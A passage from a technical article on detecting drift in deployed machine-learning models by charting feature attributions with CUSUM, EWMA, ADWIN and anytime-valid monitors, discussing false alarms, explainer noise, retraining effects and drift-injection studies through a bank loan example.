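Statisticians compare charts by their *average run length*, the mean number of windows until an alarm, stated separately for no change and for a given change. The comparison of 8 weeks with 44 was slightly unfair, because the CUSUM's low threshold makes it more prone to false alarms. With no change it sounds about every 170 weeks, against 370 for the three-sigma chart. Raising *h* from four standard deviations to five, or 0.10 in the example, removes the unfairness. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives these run lengths for normally distributed, independent figures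 whose mean and standard deviation are known:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM, *h* = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

A CUSUM chart can give fewer false alarms than a three-sigma chart and still detect a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast. The three-sigma chart is faster only for shifts of three standard deviations or more, so engineers often run both.

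The allowance *k* determines which shifts the chart detects best. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting *k* to half the shift one wants to detect, and notes that no other chart with the same run length when nothing has changed will then detect that shift sooner. The bank can also start both totals at half the threshold, which is useful for checking whether a data feed it has just repaired is working. This cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 windows to 6.35, while the run length when nothing has changed falls only from 465 to 430.

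The last column belongs to the *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA), which charts a smoothed version of the series:

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)\,z_{t-1}$$

With λ = 0.2, an EWMA chart gives this week's figure a weight of 20 percent, last week's 16 percent, and earlier weeks' progressively less. A small λ makes the chart behave like a CUSUM, and a λ of 1 makes it a Shewhart chart. A well-tuned EWMA and a well-tuned CUSUM perform about equally well.

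Two other detectors differ more, because they have no fixed reference. The *Page–Hinkley test*, which Szandala and Raczkowski use in their timing experiments, adds up deviations as CUSUM does but measures them from the average of all the figures so far, including those since the change. In the worked example, this average falls from 0.197 in week 3 to 0.184 in week 11, so a figure of 0.18 is then only 0.004 below it. The effect is small if the change comes after a hundred stable weeks, and large if it comes early or very slowly.

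*ADWIN*, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values and checks every way of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and discards the older part. This helps a system that retrains itself use only data that are still relevant. The method is less suitable for early warning because it treats the new level as normal after each report. A bank that wants to measure how far its model's behavior has moved since approval needs a fixed reference.

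### Fifty charts at once

A run length of 465 windows is almost nine years for weekly windows, but only 19 days for the hourly batches in which Amazon's service analyzes data. Charting every feature makes false alarms more frequent. If fifty features vary independently and each chart has a run length of 465, the charts together produce 50/465, or about 0.11, false alarms per window. That is one about every nine windows, or about six a year for the bank and two or three a day for an hourly service.

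The bank could raise the thresholds. Each chart needs a run length of about 23,000 windows to bring the whole set back to one false alarm in 465. By a standard approximation, this requires a threshold of 8.9 standard deviations instead of 5, and the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows from 10 windows to 18. But features are rarely independent. Income and debt scores tend to move together when the mix of applicants changes, so false alarms come in clusters and the time between clusters is longer than nine windows. The bank would have to estimate the correlations to know how much longer.

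Another remedy is to combine all the features in one chart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) does this for medical images. The researchers use a neural network to turn each image into a list of features, measure how far that list lies from the average of the training images, and plot the distance on three-sigma and CUSUM charts. In a simulated clinic with 100 chest X-rays a day, the share of out-of-distribution images rose from at most 1 percent to between 3 and 5 percent, and the charts detected the change within two days. *Sustaining model performance for covid-19 detection from dynamic audio data* (Ganitidis, Athanasiou and colleagues, 2024) applies CUSUM to a distance between batches of new and old cough recordings. Both studies chart inputs, but the same calculation works on a list of attributions.

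One of the distances that Zamzmi and colleagues use, the *Mahalanobis distance*, takes correlations into account:

$$D = \sqrt{(\phi - m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi - m)}$$

Here φ is one applicant's list of attributions, *m* is the reference average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference data. This distance detects the re-pairing of incomes and debts that left both mean absolute scores unchanged. In week 1, all four applicants are at a distance of 1.4 because high income scores go with high debt scores. After the re-pairing, two are at 3.4 and two are at 10.

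A combined chart makes a change in one feature harder to detect. Suppose the bank measures each of fifty independent weekly averages in standard deviations from its reference mean, and charts the sum of their squares. With no change, the sum has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If one feature's average shifts by a full standard deviation, the mean of the sum rises to 51. That is only a tenth of the sum's standard deviation, so the chart would take a very long time to signal the change. If all fifty shift by that much, the mean rises to 100 and the alarm sounds almost at once. A combined chart is therefore better at detecting broad changes, such as a new kind of customer, than a single broken data field. It also doesn't show which feature moved, though the bank can look that up after the alarm.

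### When the textbook assumptions fail

The run lengths in the table assume that the bank knows the true mean and standard deviation, but it has to estimate them, and estimates from a short reference window are poor. After 25 reference weeks, the estimated mean is typically off by a fifth of a standard deviation. CUSUM responds to this error as it would to a real shift of the same size, so by the approximation used above, its run length when nothing has changed falls from 465 weeks to about 190. With only three reference weeks, as in the loan example, a typical error reduces the run length to about 28 weeks.

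Errors in the standard deviation matter too, because an estimate that is too low makes the limits too narrow. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes resampling the reference data to see how wrong the estimates could be, then widening the limits until the intended run length holds with 90 percent probability. In its example with 100 reference observations, this widens the EWMA limits by about 15 percent and slows detection only slightly.

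Successive windows may also resemble each other. The same customers return, a marketing campaign runs for a month, or the windows overlap. Such *autocorrelation* produces long runs above or below the mean, which a CUSUM adds up as if they were evidence of a shift. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, measured the effect in simulations of a model whose accuracy stays at 90 percent, with measurement noise of 5 points. The first 40 measurements served as the reference and the monitors watched the next 160. Over 1,000 runs, these shares ended in a false alarm:

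| Monitor | Independent noise | Autocorrelated noise |
|---|---|---|
| *t*-test at the 5 percent level, repeated | 80.6% | 96.1% |
| *t*-test with a stricter level to allow for repetition | 14.8% | 44.8% |
| CUSUM schemes | 3.5% | 10.6–12.5% |

The first row shows the result of running an ordinary significance test on every new window, which is easy to do with standard software. Each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one grows with every test. The stricter level should have brought the total down to 5 percent or less. It probably failed because the formula allows for noise in the latest average but not in the reference average. The CUSUM schemes use limits that widen over time to keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole period near a chosen level. They work as intended when the noise is independent, but autocorrelation still triples the false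 alarm rate.

Heinrichs charts accuracy and the model's confidence rather than attributions, but the false-alarm figures should carry over to any series with the same kind of noise, since the arithmetic doesn't depend on what the series measures. In practice, the variance estimate should include the covariances between nearby windows. If the correlation is 0.4 between adjacent windows and fades geometrically with distance, the standard deviation of a long sum is about one and a half times what it would be if the windows were uncorrelated.

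Seasons cause a more regular kind of dependence. If people borrow more before Christmas, the debt series will rise every December, and a chart with a fixed mean will raise an alarm every year. The bank can compare each December with the previous one, or subtract the usual seasonal pattern and chart the remainder. But it needs at least two or three years of data to learn a yearly pattern, and it may replace the model before then. Daily and weekly cycles are easier to learn, because a few months contain many of them.

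Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, designed a CUSUM for a medical setting in which the starting performance is uncertain and the mix of patients keeps changing. They re-estimate the baseline using only earlier patients, simulate how much the chart would vary if nothing had changed, and adjust the limit as they go. The chart monitors the model's calibration by checking only whether the outcome has become more or less common at a given predicted risk, so it can work despite a changing mix of patients. A chart of a frozen model's attributions cannot exclude changes in the inputs in this way, because those attributions change only when the inputs do.

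### Changes large enough to matter

More data make a chart more sensitive, and eventually too sensitive. Heinrichs points out that with enough measurements a monitor will notice that accuracy has slipped from 95 percent to 94.99 percent, which nobody would retrain a model over. The proposed solution is to choose a tolerance Δ and raise the alarm only on convincing evidence that

$$|\mu(t) - \mu_0| > \Delta$$

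In the simulation with stable accuracy, a tolerance of 1 point cut the false alarm rate of the repeated *t*-test from 80.6 to 30.2 percent, and a tolerance of 2 points cut it to 3.3 percent. The rate for Heinrichs' method, which estimates a smooth curve through the measurements and tests its largest deviation, fell from 4.9 to 0.6 percent. However, changes just above the tolerance are harder to detect. When accuracy fell gradually by 20 points and the tolerance was 18, Heinrichs' method raised an alarm in only 21 percent of runs with 40 measurements per period, and in 76 percent with 200.

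Nigenda and colleagues build a similar tolerance into Amazon's tests on input data, where customers can set how far apart two means or two distributions may be. For attributions, the natural unit for the tolerance is the unit of the prediction, because each score is a contribution to the prediction. The bank could ignore any shift in the average debt score smaller than 1, meaning one predicted default in a hundred. This would filter out changes too small to affect its decisions, but not large, harmless changes such as a real rise in debt that the model handles correctly.

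### Alarms that stay valid at any time

A CUSUM with a fixed threshold will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough, and the run length is only the average time until that happens. *Anytime-valid* monitoring gives a stronger guarantee by keeping the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, such as 5 percent, however long the monitor runs.

In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) builds such a monitor for calibration. It records where each outcome falls within the range the model predicted, and ranks that position among all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor tracks the fortune of an imaginary gambler who starts with one euro and bets at fair odds on where the next rank will fall, putting more money on places where earlier ranks have clustered. While nothing changes, no betting strategy can make money on average,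 and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 euros to one in 20. After a change, the ranks cluster and the bets start to make money, and the monitor raises an alarm when the fortune reaches 20 euros. Because nobody knows when a change will begin, the monitor splits the initial stake over all possible starting times.

Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 stable cases followed by 2,500 after a change, against detectors from a standard Python library at their default settings. The delays are average numbers of cases:

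| Detector | False alarms on stable data | Delay, sudden change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, change spreading in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anytime-valid monitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 |

ADWIN beat the anytime-valid monitor on every measure here. However, its guarantee covers only one check at a time, so its false alarms would accumulate on a longer stream, while those of the anytime-valid monitor can't exceed 5 percent in total. For a service that will run for three months, ADWIN may well be the better choice. The Page–Hinkley result mostly shows the danger of default settings, because a threshold that suits one series can be far too low for another with a larger scale. Page–Hinkley's short delays come from the 0.4 percent of streams in which it hadn't already raised an alarm before the change.

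Farran's version requires the correct outcomes, but the betting scheme works on any series of numbers that can be ranked, including attributions. It can also monitor many features at once. If each of fifty monitors has at most a 0.1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, the chance that any of them does is at most 5 percent, whether or not the features are independent. Each fortune then has to reach 1,000 instead of 20 to raise an alarm. Because fortunes grow by multiplication, that takes a little over twice as long at a steady rate of growth.

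Detection could still be too slow. A delay of 77 cases is negligible for a model that scores thousands of people a day, but 77 weekly averages take a year and a half to collect, so the bank should rank individual applicants' scores instead. Farran also warns that detection slows after a long stable period, because new data has to outweigh more old data. The guarantee holds only if successive cases are independent and come from the same distribution while nothing is wrong. Normal seasonal changes, such as those in December, break that condition, so the bank would have to remove the seasonal pattern first, as it would for a CUSUM.

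## How attribution methods produce false alarms

A control chart raises an alarm over any lasting shift in the series, including one caused by how the bank calculates its attributions. Averaging over a week's applicants removes most of the calculation errors that vary at random from one applicant to the next. But it doesn't reduce an error that pushes every applicant's attribution in the same direction, even with 10,000 applicants.

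### Sampling noise

Exact Shapley values for a model with 30 features can require predictions for about a billion combinations of present and absent features. *Kernel SHAP*, the usual approximation for models of any type, samples the combinations and estimates the scores by regression. *LIME*, an older method, generates thousands of random variations on one applicant, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear model that gives most weight to the variations closest to the original applicant. Its coefficients are the attributions. Both methods give slightly different scores each time they run, even on the same applicant.

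Attributions for models built from decision trees can be computed without sampling noise. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, describe an algorithm, now known as TreeSHAP, that uses the structure of the trees to compute exact Shapley values quickly. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, compared Kernel SHAP's estimates with these exact values on eight datasets. With ten predictions per feature, the typical error of the standard Kernel SHAP software ranged from almost nothing on the smallest dataset to about 15 percent of the overall size of the scores on the hardest. Their own method, which samples feature combinations of every size equally often, reduced the 15 percent to 12 and roughly halved the average squared error across datasets.

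The noise between runs of an attribution method can be very small. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then used Kernel SHAP and LIME to explain its predictions for the same 120 people several times. Between runs, the Kernel SHAP score for age moved by a median of 0.03 percentage points of predicted probability. LIME's scores are in different units, but as a share of each person's total attribution, they moved about five times as much as Kernel SHAP's.

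In a plain average over 1,000 applicants, independent errors shrink by a factor of about 32. The mean absolute score behaves differently, because taking absolute values turns negative errors into positive ones. If the model ignores a feature and the noise in its score is normal with standard deviation σ, the mean absolute score settles at

$$E|\varepsilon| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

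no matter how many applicants the bank explains. This does no harm while σ stays the same. But if an engineer halves the number of sampled combinations to save money, σ rises by about 40 percent, and the score of the ignored feature rises with it. Features whose scores are large compared with the noise hardly move.

### A new background

For the linear loan model, replacing the background changes each score by

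$$\phi_j^{\text{new}} - \phi_j^{\text{old}} = -\beta_j\,(\mu_j^{\text{new}} - \mu_j^{\text{old}})$$

The applicant's values do not appear in this formula, so every applicant's score changes by the same amount. Suppose the bank draws a new sample of past applicants whose average debt is 25 instead of 20. Every debt score falls by 2.5, and the four applicants of week 1 go from +5, −5, +1 and −1 to +2.5, −7.5, −1.5 and −3.5. Their mean absolute score rises from 3.0 to 3.75. This exceeds the limit of 3.6, so the alarm sounds, although the applicants, the formula and all four predictions are unchanged.

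Smaller differences between backgrounds can also cause false alarms. If debts have a standard deviation of 10 and the bank draws 100 new background rows each week, the sample's average debt will typically differ from the true average by about 1, which shifts every debt score by 0.5. Chance differences among 10,000 weekly applicants would typically move the average debt score by only 0.05. The background would then contribute ten times as much variation as the applicants, and explaining more applicants would not reduce the background's share.

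*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by explaining the same predictions with five different random backgrounds of 100 rows. For a neural network trained on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the most important feature for a given borrower differed in 42.9 percent of pairs of runs. Yet the distance between the two runs' scores almost never exceeded the researchers' reference level for random scores. The leading features had such similar scores that small changes reordered them. On two smaller datasets, the leading feature kept its place in 96 to 97 percent of runs. Some of the variation may come from Kernel SHAP's sampling of feature combinations, which the researchers could not fully control.

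These rankings are for single borrowers, and a ranking of weekly averages should be steadier unless the averages are also nearly tied. Still, an alarm based on rank order, like Amazon's, is more prone to this error than one based on the size of the change.

*RelShap* (2026), by contrast, argues that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect as long as it matches the distribution of the training data. This helps someone who explains a model once, but a bank that refreshes its reference data from recent applicants stops meeting that condition as soon as the applicants change.

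### Correlated features and retraining

Suppose the bank's data include both yearly and monthly income, so one is always twelve times the other. A model that multiplies yearly income by −0.2 makes the same predictions as one that multiplies yearly income by −0.1 and monthly income by −1.2. For an applicant who earns 40 a year, yearly income gets a score of +2 under the first model, while each feature gets +1 under the second. These scores don't change while the model is frozen and the background is fixed. But when the bank retrains the model, the scores can shift from one feature to the other just because the software processed the data in a different order.

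In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 50 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on artificial data containing groups of features whose correlation was 0.9. Two features from the same group swapped places in the importance ranking in 48 percent of pairs of models, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Features from different groups swapped in under 2 percent. High correlation alone isn't enough to cause frequent swaps. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance swapped in only 2 percent of pairs.

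The paper also proves that no feature ranking can at once agree with every model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair of features. If two equally good models rank income and debt in opposite orders, any fixed ranking of the two features contradicts one of the models.

Explaining more applicants doesn't help, because the difference lies in the models. Averaging the scores over several retrained models does. If the average gap between two features' scores is Δ and the gap varies between retrainings with standard deviation σ, the number of models needed to keep reversals down to 5 percent is

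$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

A gap half as large as its standard deviation requires averaging 11 models. For the least stable pair in the breast cancer data, the reversal rate was 45 percent with one model and still 30 percent with averages of 25. The rate was zero with averages of 50, but the researchers had only 50 models, so every average included all of them.

An average over 25 models describes the training procedure more than the model in use, which gives a bank that deploys one model a further reason to hesitate. Adding up the scores of correlated features before charting them takes less computation. In the example, the two kinds of income together score +2 under either model. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives theoretical support for this approach, showing that group scores can represent some very simple functions of correlated features that single-feature scores cannot.

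Retraining also changes attributions in ways that go beyond correlated pairs. On the breast cancer data, which has 30 features and only 569 patients, Caraker and colleagues compared it with the noise in Kernel SHAP. They counted a pair of features as unstable if its order reversed in more than 10 percent of cases:

| What differed between runs | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP with a new background of 50 rows | 11% |
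| Kernel SHAP with a new background of 200 rows | 4% |
| The neural network, retrained with a new random seed | 87% |

Hwang and colleagues also found that retraining generally mattered more on small datasets, but on their two datasets of about 45,000 rows the explainer caused more disagreement than retraining did. A large lender may therefore get more false alarms from a careless choice of background data than from its monthly retraining.

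Attributions also depend on the type of model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained each of its models 20 times and compared the five most important features. The average overlap (shared features divided by all features in either list) was 0.80 and 0.76 for two kinds of tree model but only 0.38 for a neural network. Between different types of model it averaged 0.44, even though their accuracies were within four percentage points. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) likewise treats differences between model types as structural rather than as noise from retraining. A bank that replaces a linear model with boosted trees should therefore start a new chart of its attributions.

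An alarm after retraining correctly shows that the new model relies on different features, but it is a false warning of failure if the new model is just as accurate. The information can still be useful, because two models with equal accuracy today may fail under different conditions. If the monthly income field breaks, only the model that uses it will become less accurate.

### Small changes in the input

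Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2017 that they could alter an image too slightly for a person to notice, leave the classifier's answer unchanged, and still get a very different map of important pixels. They searched for alterations that would do this, so their result shows how large the effect can be when someone causes it deliberately. Random disturbances to individual inputs would seldom change the map as much, and their effects would partly cancel in a weekly average.

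Routine data processing can disturb attributions more systematically. Patel kept the census model frozen but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a band, as might happen if another department started storing ages in groups. With three bands of equal width, everybody under about 41 became 29. The predicted class changed for only 5.8 percent of people, and the model's ability to rank people by income hardly fell (its AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, went from 0.914 to 0.910). Yet for 94 percent of people, the class stayed the same while the SHAP score for age moved by more than the noise of nearly all repeat runs. With ten bands, this still happened for around half of people.

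A change can exceed the noise and still be small, because the noise is only 0.03 percentage points. The median change in the score for age was about 2 percentage points with three equal bands and 0.1 with ten, and the three most important features typically stayed the same. Patel also proves that, for Kernel SHAP, grouping ages in this way is the same calculation as giving the original model a rounded age and a rounded background, so the explanation changed because the model received different information.

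Averaging removes the effect only if people's ages are spread evenly enough within each band for the errors to cancel. Otherwise the attribution series jumps on the day the storage format changes and stays at its new level. The resulting alarm would be false as a warning of lost accuracy, though the bank would probably want to know that someone had changed its data.

### Disagreement between methods

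Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods often disagree about the same prediction, and that practitioners have no reliable way to decide between them. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreement among 12 methods applied to neural networks that diagnose heart conditions from electrocardiograms. Correlations reached 0.96 between methods with similar mathematics but were uniformly low between different families of methods.

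Disagreement between attribution methods doesn't directly affect a chart that uses only one. But the series will jump if the bank switches methods or a software update changes a default setting. Two banks with the same model and applicants could also get different alarms because they chose different methods, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

A worse problem is that some methods' attributions depend little on the model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking for this by replacing the trained weights with random numbers and seeing whether the attributions change. Some popular methods for images produced almost the same picture for the randomized model as for the trained one. Arends and colleagues repeated the check on a network that detects atrial fibrillation, randomizing it layer by layer. The correlation with the original attributions fell to nearly zero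 for most methods, including those based on Shapley values, but not for saliency, SmoothGrad or guided backpropagation.

One of these, SmoothGrad, was also the most consistent of the 12 methods when the researchers retrained the networks from different starting points. Its average correlation was 0.82, while most methods scored between about 0.4 and 0.65. SmoothGrad may have been steady partly because its results depended less on the networks' weights. It would give few false alarms after retraining, but it might also miss a retraining that went badly wrong.

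### Different models with the same score

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what a feature's score can reveal about a model's behavior. The theorem covers methods, including SHAP, whose scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction on the background data, and which treat each feature separately when the model does. Suppose someone uses a feature's score to decide between two descriptions of the model near one applicant, such as whether more debt raises or lowers the predicted risk. If the model may be any reasonably flexible function, no rule based on the score can guarantee a better combination of hits and false alarms than random guessing.

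The proof keeps the model's behavior fixed near the applicant and changes it elsewhere until the score takes any desired value. For example, suppose a bank's model predicts risk from debt alone. Half of the people in the background data owe 10 and get a predicted risk of 10, and the other half owe 30 and get 20. The average prediction is 15, so an applicant who owes 30 scores +5. The bank then retrains the model, and predictions change only for people who owe less than 20. Those who owe 10 now also get 20. The background average rises to 20 and the applicant's score falls to 0, even though the model hasn't changed near a debt of 30, where owing a little more still raises the predicted risk.

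The theorem does not imply false alarms when the model is frozen and the background is fixed. After retraining, however, an applicant's attribution score can change because the model treats other people differently, or stay the same while the model's behavior near the applicant reverses. The theorem covers one applicant at a time and allows models that nobody would train on purpose. The scores of thousands of applicants together would narrow the possibilities much further. But Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on real data and found that SHAP was little better than chance at identifying whether raising a feature would raise the prediction.

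One recommendation is to test the model directly. For example, to find out whether debt still raises the predicted risk, a bank can add 1 to the debts of a few hundred applicants and measure how their predictions change. It could also chart that change every week.

### Does a monitor need correct explanations?

The best reply to all these results is that a monitor has an easier job than an explanation. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy still shows whether somebody is gaining weight, because the error cancels when we subtract last month's reading from this month's. An attribution method with a constant bias *b* would work in the same way:

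$$(m_t + b) - (m_0 + b) = m_t - m_0$$

The reply fully answers some criticisms. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that SHAP, LIME and other methods assign importance to *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the correct answer but help the model cancel out noise. For example, room temperature doesn't reveal who has a fever, but a model can use it to correct the reading of a skin thermometer. A high score for room temperature would mislead a doctor who wants to know the signs of fever, but a monitor should track room temperature because a broken room thermometer would make the model's predictions worse.

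A warning by Hwang and colleagues about *K-means* backgrounds also matters much less if the bank freezes its background. K-means backgrounds replace the background rows with a few dozen or a hundred typical cases. They gave nearly the same scores in every run, but on the large credit dataset those scores were three to eight times further from the full-background scores than the scores from random samples were. A frozen random sample is as stable as a frozen set of typical cases, so the bank can get stable scores without giving up that accuracy.

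However, biases are rarely constant when a model has interactions. For example, one version of the loan model adds four points for anyone who earns under 45 and owes more than 25. If the bank uses an applicant who earns 40 as its background, instead of the average applicant, who earns 50, the debt score rises by 2 for everybody who owes more than 25 and stays the same for everybody else. If the share of applicants with such debts grows from 10 to 30 percent, the average bias grows from 0.2 to 0.6, so the chart exaggerates a real change in the applicants. Decker and colleagues similarly warn that attribution methods are themselves sensitive to shifts and may be unreliable on drifted data.

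Subtraction also doesn't help when the alarm depends on rank order, because a constant bias that keeps income in first place would hide the week in which debt overtook it. Methods that barely respond to the model's weights pose another risk, since their attributions can stay stable even when the model changes. Subtraction therefore works best with a frozen model, a fixed background and an alarm based on differences in attribution size. It works least well just after retraining, when the bias may have changed together with the model.

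### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to run the explainer twice on the same applicants. Patel used repeat runs to show that LIME's response to grouped ages was no larger than its noise in four of six cases, which a single run per case would not have revealed. The bank can do the same with its reference weeks. If a weekly figure has a standard deviation of 0.02 and repeat runs on a single week's applicants have one of 0.015, the explainer's noise accounts for 56 percent of the variance. Removing that noise would reduce the standard deviation to 0.013 and allow tighter limits. The repeat runs must redraw everything that the weekly calculation redraws, including the background, or they will understate the noise.

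It is even better not to redraw anything. Keeping the same background removes the largest shared error, and fixing the random seeds keeps the sampled combinations the same. As the background ages, the bank may no longer want to compare applicants with people from before a recession. It can then choose a new background, recalculate the reference weeks with it and restart the chart, so that both sides of every comparison use the same background.

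The bank can also recompute attributions for its stored week 1 applicants in every window. This fixed set shows how much of a shift comes from the model and how much from new applicants. Suppose the mean absolute score for debt rises from 3.0 to 4.8 after a retraining, while the score for the fixed set rises from 3.0 to 3.6. The model accounts for 0.6 of the increase and the change in applicants for the other 1.2. The split depends somewhat on the order of the comparison. If the bank first ran the new applicants through the old model and got a score of 4.0, it would attribute 1.0 of the increase to the applicants and 0.8 to the model.

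The medical study *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) uses this control, explaining every retrained model on the same 200 patients with the same background data. Caraker and colleagues found that 37 percent of feature pairs were unstable when each of their 50 retrained tree models had its own training and test patients. The figure fell to 23 percent when all the models shared the same training and test patients.

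With a frozen model, fixed seeds and a fixed background, the scores of the fixed set should not change, apart from rounding. Any other change means that somebody has changed the model or the software. Haug, Braun and colleagues (2022), in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams*, point out that the bank can also detect changes in the scores without computing any attributions. The scores add up to the prediction minus the background average, so if that difference changes for a stored applicant, at least one score must have changed too. But this test misses credit that moves between features while the total stays the same, as with yearly and monthly income. Any fixed set also misses changes in how the model treats people unlike those on file.

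The bank also has to decide how many applicants to explain. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 borrowers once, so a large lender without a tree model will have to take a sample. It can choose the sample size with the *bootstrap*. The bank draws applicants at random, with replacement, from a reference week, recalculates the weekly figure, and repeats this at least a thousand times to see how much the figure varies. If 400 applicants give a standard deviation of 0.04 and the bank wants 0.02, it needs four times as many, or 1,600.

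Spending the budget on new applicants is better than explaining the same ones repeatedly. With *n* applicants explained *r* times each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2/r}{n}$$

where $\sigma_a$ measures how much applicants differ and $\sigma_e$ how noisy the explainer is. For a fixed number of explanations *nr*, this is smallest when *r* is 1. The formula counts only errors that are independent between applicants, and so does a bootstrap that resamples only applicants. If the background still changes from week to week, the bank has to resample that too, or it will choose a sample that looks large enough and still get false alarms.

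## Experiments with drift injected into tabular data

To test whether attributions respond to harm, researchers need to know what changed and how much harm it did. They seldom know this for live systems, so most studies alter an ordinary table of data in a known way and compare a model's attributions before and after. The results depend heavily on whether the model keeps learning.

### Models that learn from a stream

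Some models update themselves as each new labeled case arrives. In *Detecting concept drift in data streams using model explanation*, Demšar and Bosnić (2018) built a drift detector for such models. The detector repeatedly computes explanations and tracks how much they change. It works with any classifier, and Demšar and Bosnić report that it detected concept drift better than their baseline methods.

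The rule that attributions can't reveal concept drift applies only to frozen models. If a recession makes debt riskier and a bank refits its loan model every week, the coefficient on debt rises as defaults come in, and the attribution scores for debt rise with it. But the bank could count those defaults as prediction errors on the same day, so the attributions give no earlier warning.

Haug and colleagues compared their attribution-based detector with the natural alternative, counting errors. Their detector tracks the sum of the attributions, which equals the prediction minus the background average. It groups similar cases, keeps up to 200 recent ones in each group, and uses a *t*-test to compare the older half with the newer half. The 11 test streams included an IQ test whose tasks change partway through, and six standard datasets in which the researchers shuffled the values of the most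 informative half of the features.

Each detector's score was the average of the share of known drifts it caught and the share of its alarms that were right. The new detector scored 0.58, and ADWIN, applied here to the model's errors, scored 0.56. Five others scored between 0.42 and 0.56. None of them did well, because a detector that sounded an alarm constantly would catch every drift and so score at least 0.5. The new detector was not reliably faster either, beating ADWIN on five streams and losing on six. On one census dataset it needed 204 cases to detect the drift, compared with ADWIN's 1,851, but on a synthetic stream with gradual drift it needed 13,251, compared with ADWIN's 5,987.

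The method was more successful at saving computation. When Haug and colleagues recalculated a person's SHAP scores only after an alarm for similar people, they avoided 56 to 96 percent of the recalculations on four datasets, and the scores stayed close to the true ones.

### Telling old attributions from new ones

A frozen model doesn't learn from new labels, so its attributions can change only when its inputs do. The explanation shift detector of Mougan and colleagues tests for such changes. It computes attributions for held-out reference cases and for new cases, then trains a logistic regression on half of them to predict from the attributions whether a case is new. The AUC, measured on the other half, is the probability that the detector scores a random new case higher than a random reference case. An AUC near 0.5 means that the detector can't tell the two groups apart. The regression's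 coefficients show which features' attributions distinguish the new cases.

Unlike a *p*-value, the AUC doesn't become more extreme just because the sample is large. If the detector's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, an AUC of 0.60 means the two groups' average scores are 0.36 standard deviations apart, and an AUC of 0.70 means they are 0.74 standard deviations apart.

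Logistic regression is limited as a detector, though, because it adds up the attributions with one weight per feature and so responds mainly to changes in their averages. For example, when the four loan applicants' debt scores went from +5, −5, +1 and −1 to +10, −10, +2 and −2, every score doubled, but the average stayed at zero and the AUC is exactly 0.5. A detector built from decision trees could learn that extreme scores in either direction come from new applicants.

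Mougan and colleagues tested their detector on US census data. They trained boosted trees on Californians surveyed in 2014 to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then applied the model to 2018 data from every state and Puerto Rico. California had changed least. The detector's AUC was highest for Puerto Rico, and its coefficients linked this to citizenship status. When the model predicted employment instead, the AUC stayed below 0.60 everywhere except Puerto Rico. For income, Kansas stood out, with place of birth among the leading features. The result thus depends on what the model predicts as well as on how the populations differ, which is the reason for using attributions.

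The test did not measure the model's accuracy. The survey records how long each person's commute takes, so the researchers could have checked whether the model was least accurate where the AUC was highest. They treated these times as unavailable, as they would be in deployment, and say that the method can't predict a loss of performance. The model's attributions for Puerto Ricans differ from those for Californians, but it may have predicted both groups' commutes equally well.

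### Noise in five datasets

Zafar and colleagues did measure performance. They used a survey of consumer spending, the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, German credit applications, a dataset called Communities and Crime, and synthetic data. On 70 percent of each they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and an XGBoost model, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They then damaged the remaining 30 percent in one of two ways:

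$$x' = x + \varepsilon, \quad \varepsilon \sim N(0, 1)$$

$$x' = u\,x + s\,d, \quad u \sim U(1.5,\ 3.5), \quad d = \pm 1$$

The first adds Gaussian noise. The second, which they call uniform noise, stretches a feature by a random factor *u* and shifts it up or down by an amount *s* chosen to worsen the model's performance. They also ran one test with natural drift, training on the consumer survey from 2017 to 2019 and testing on 2020, when the pandemic changed people's spending.

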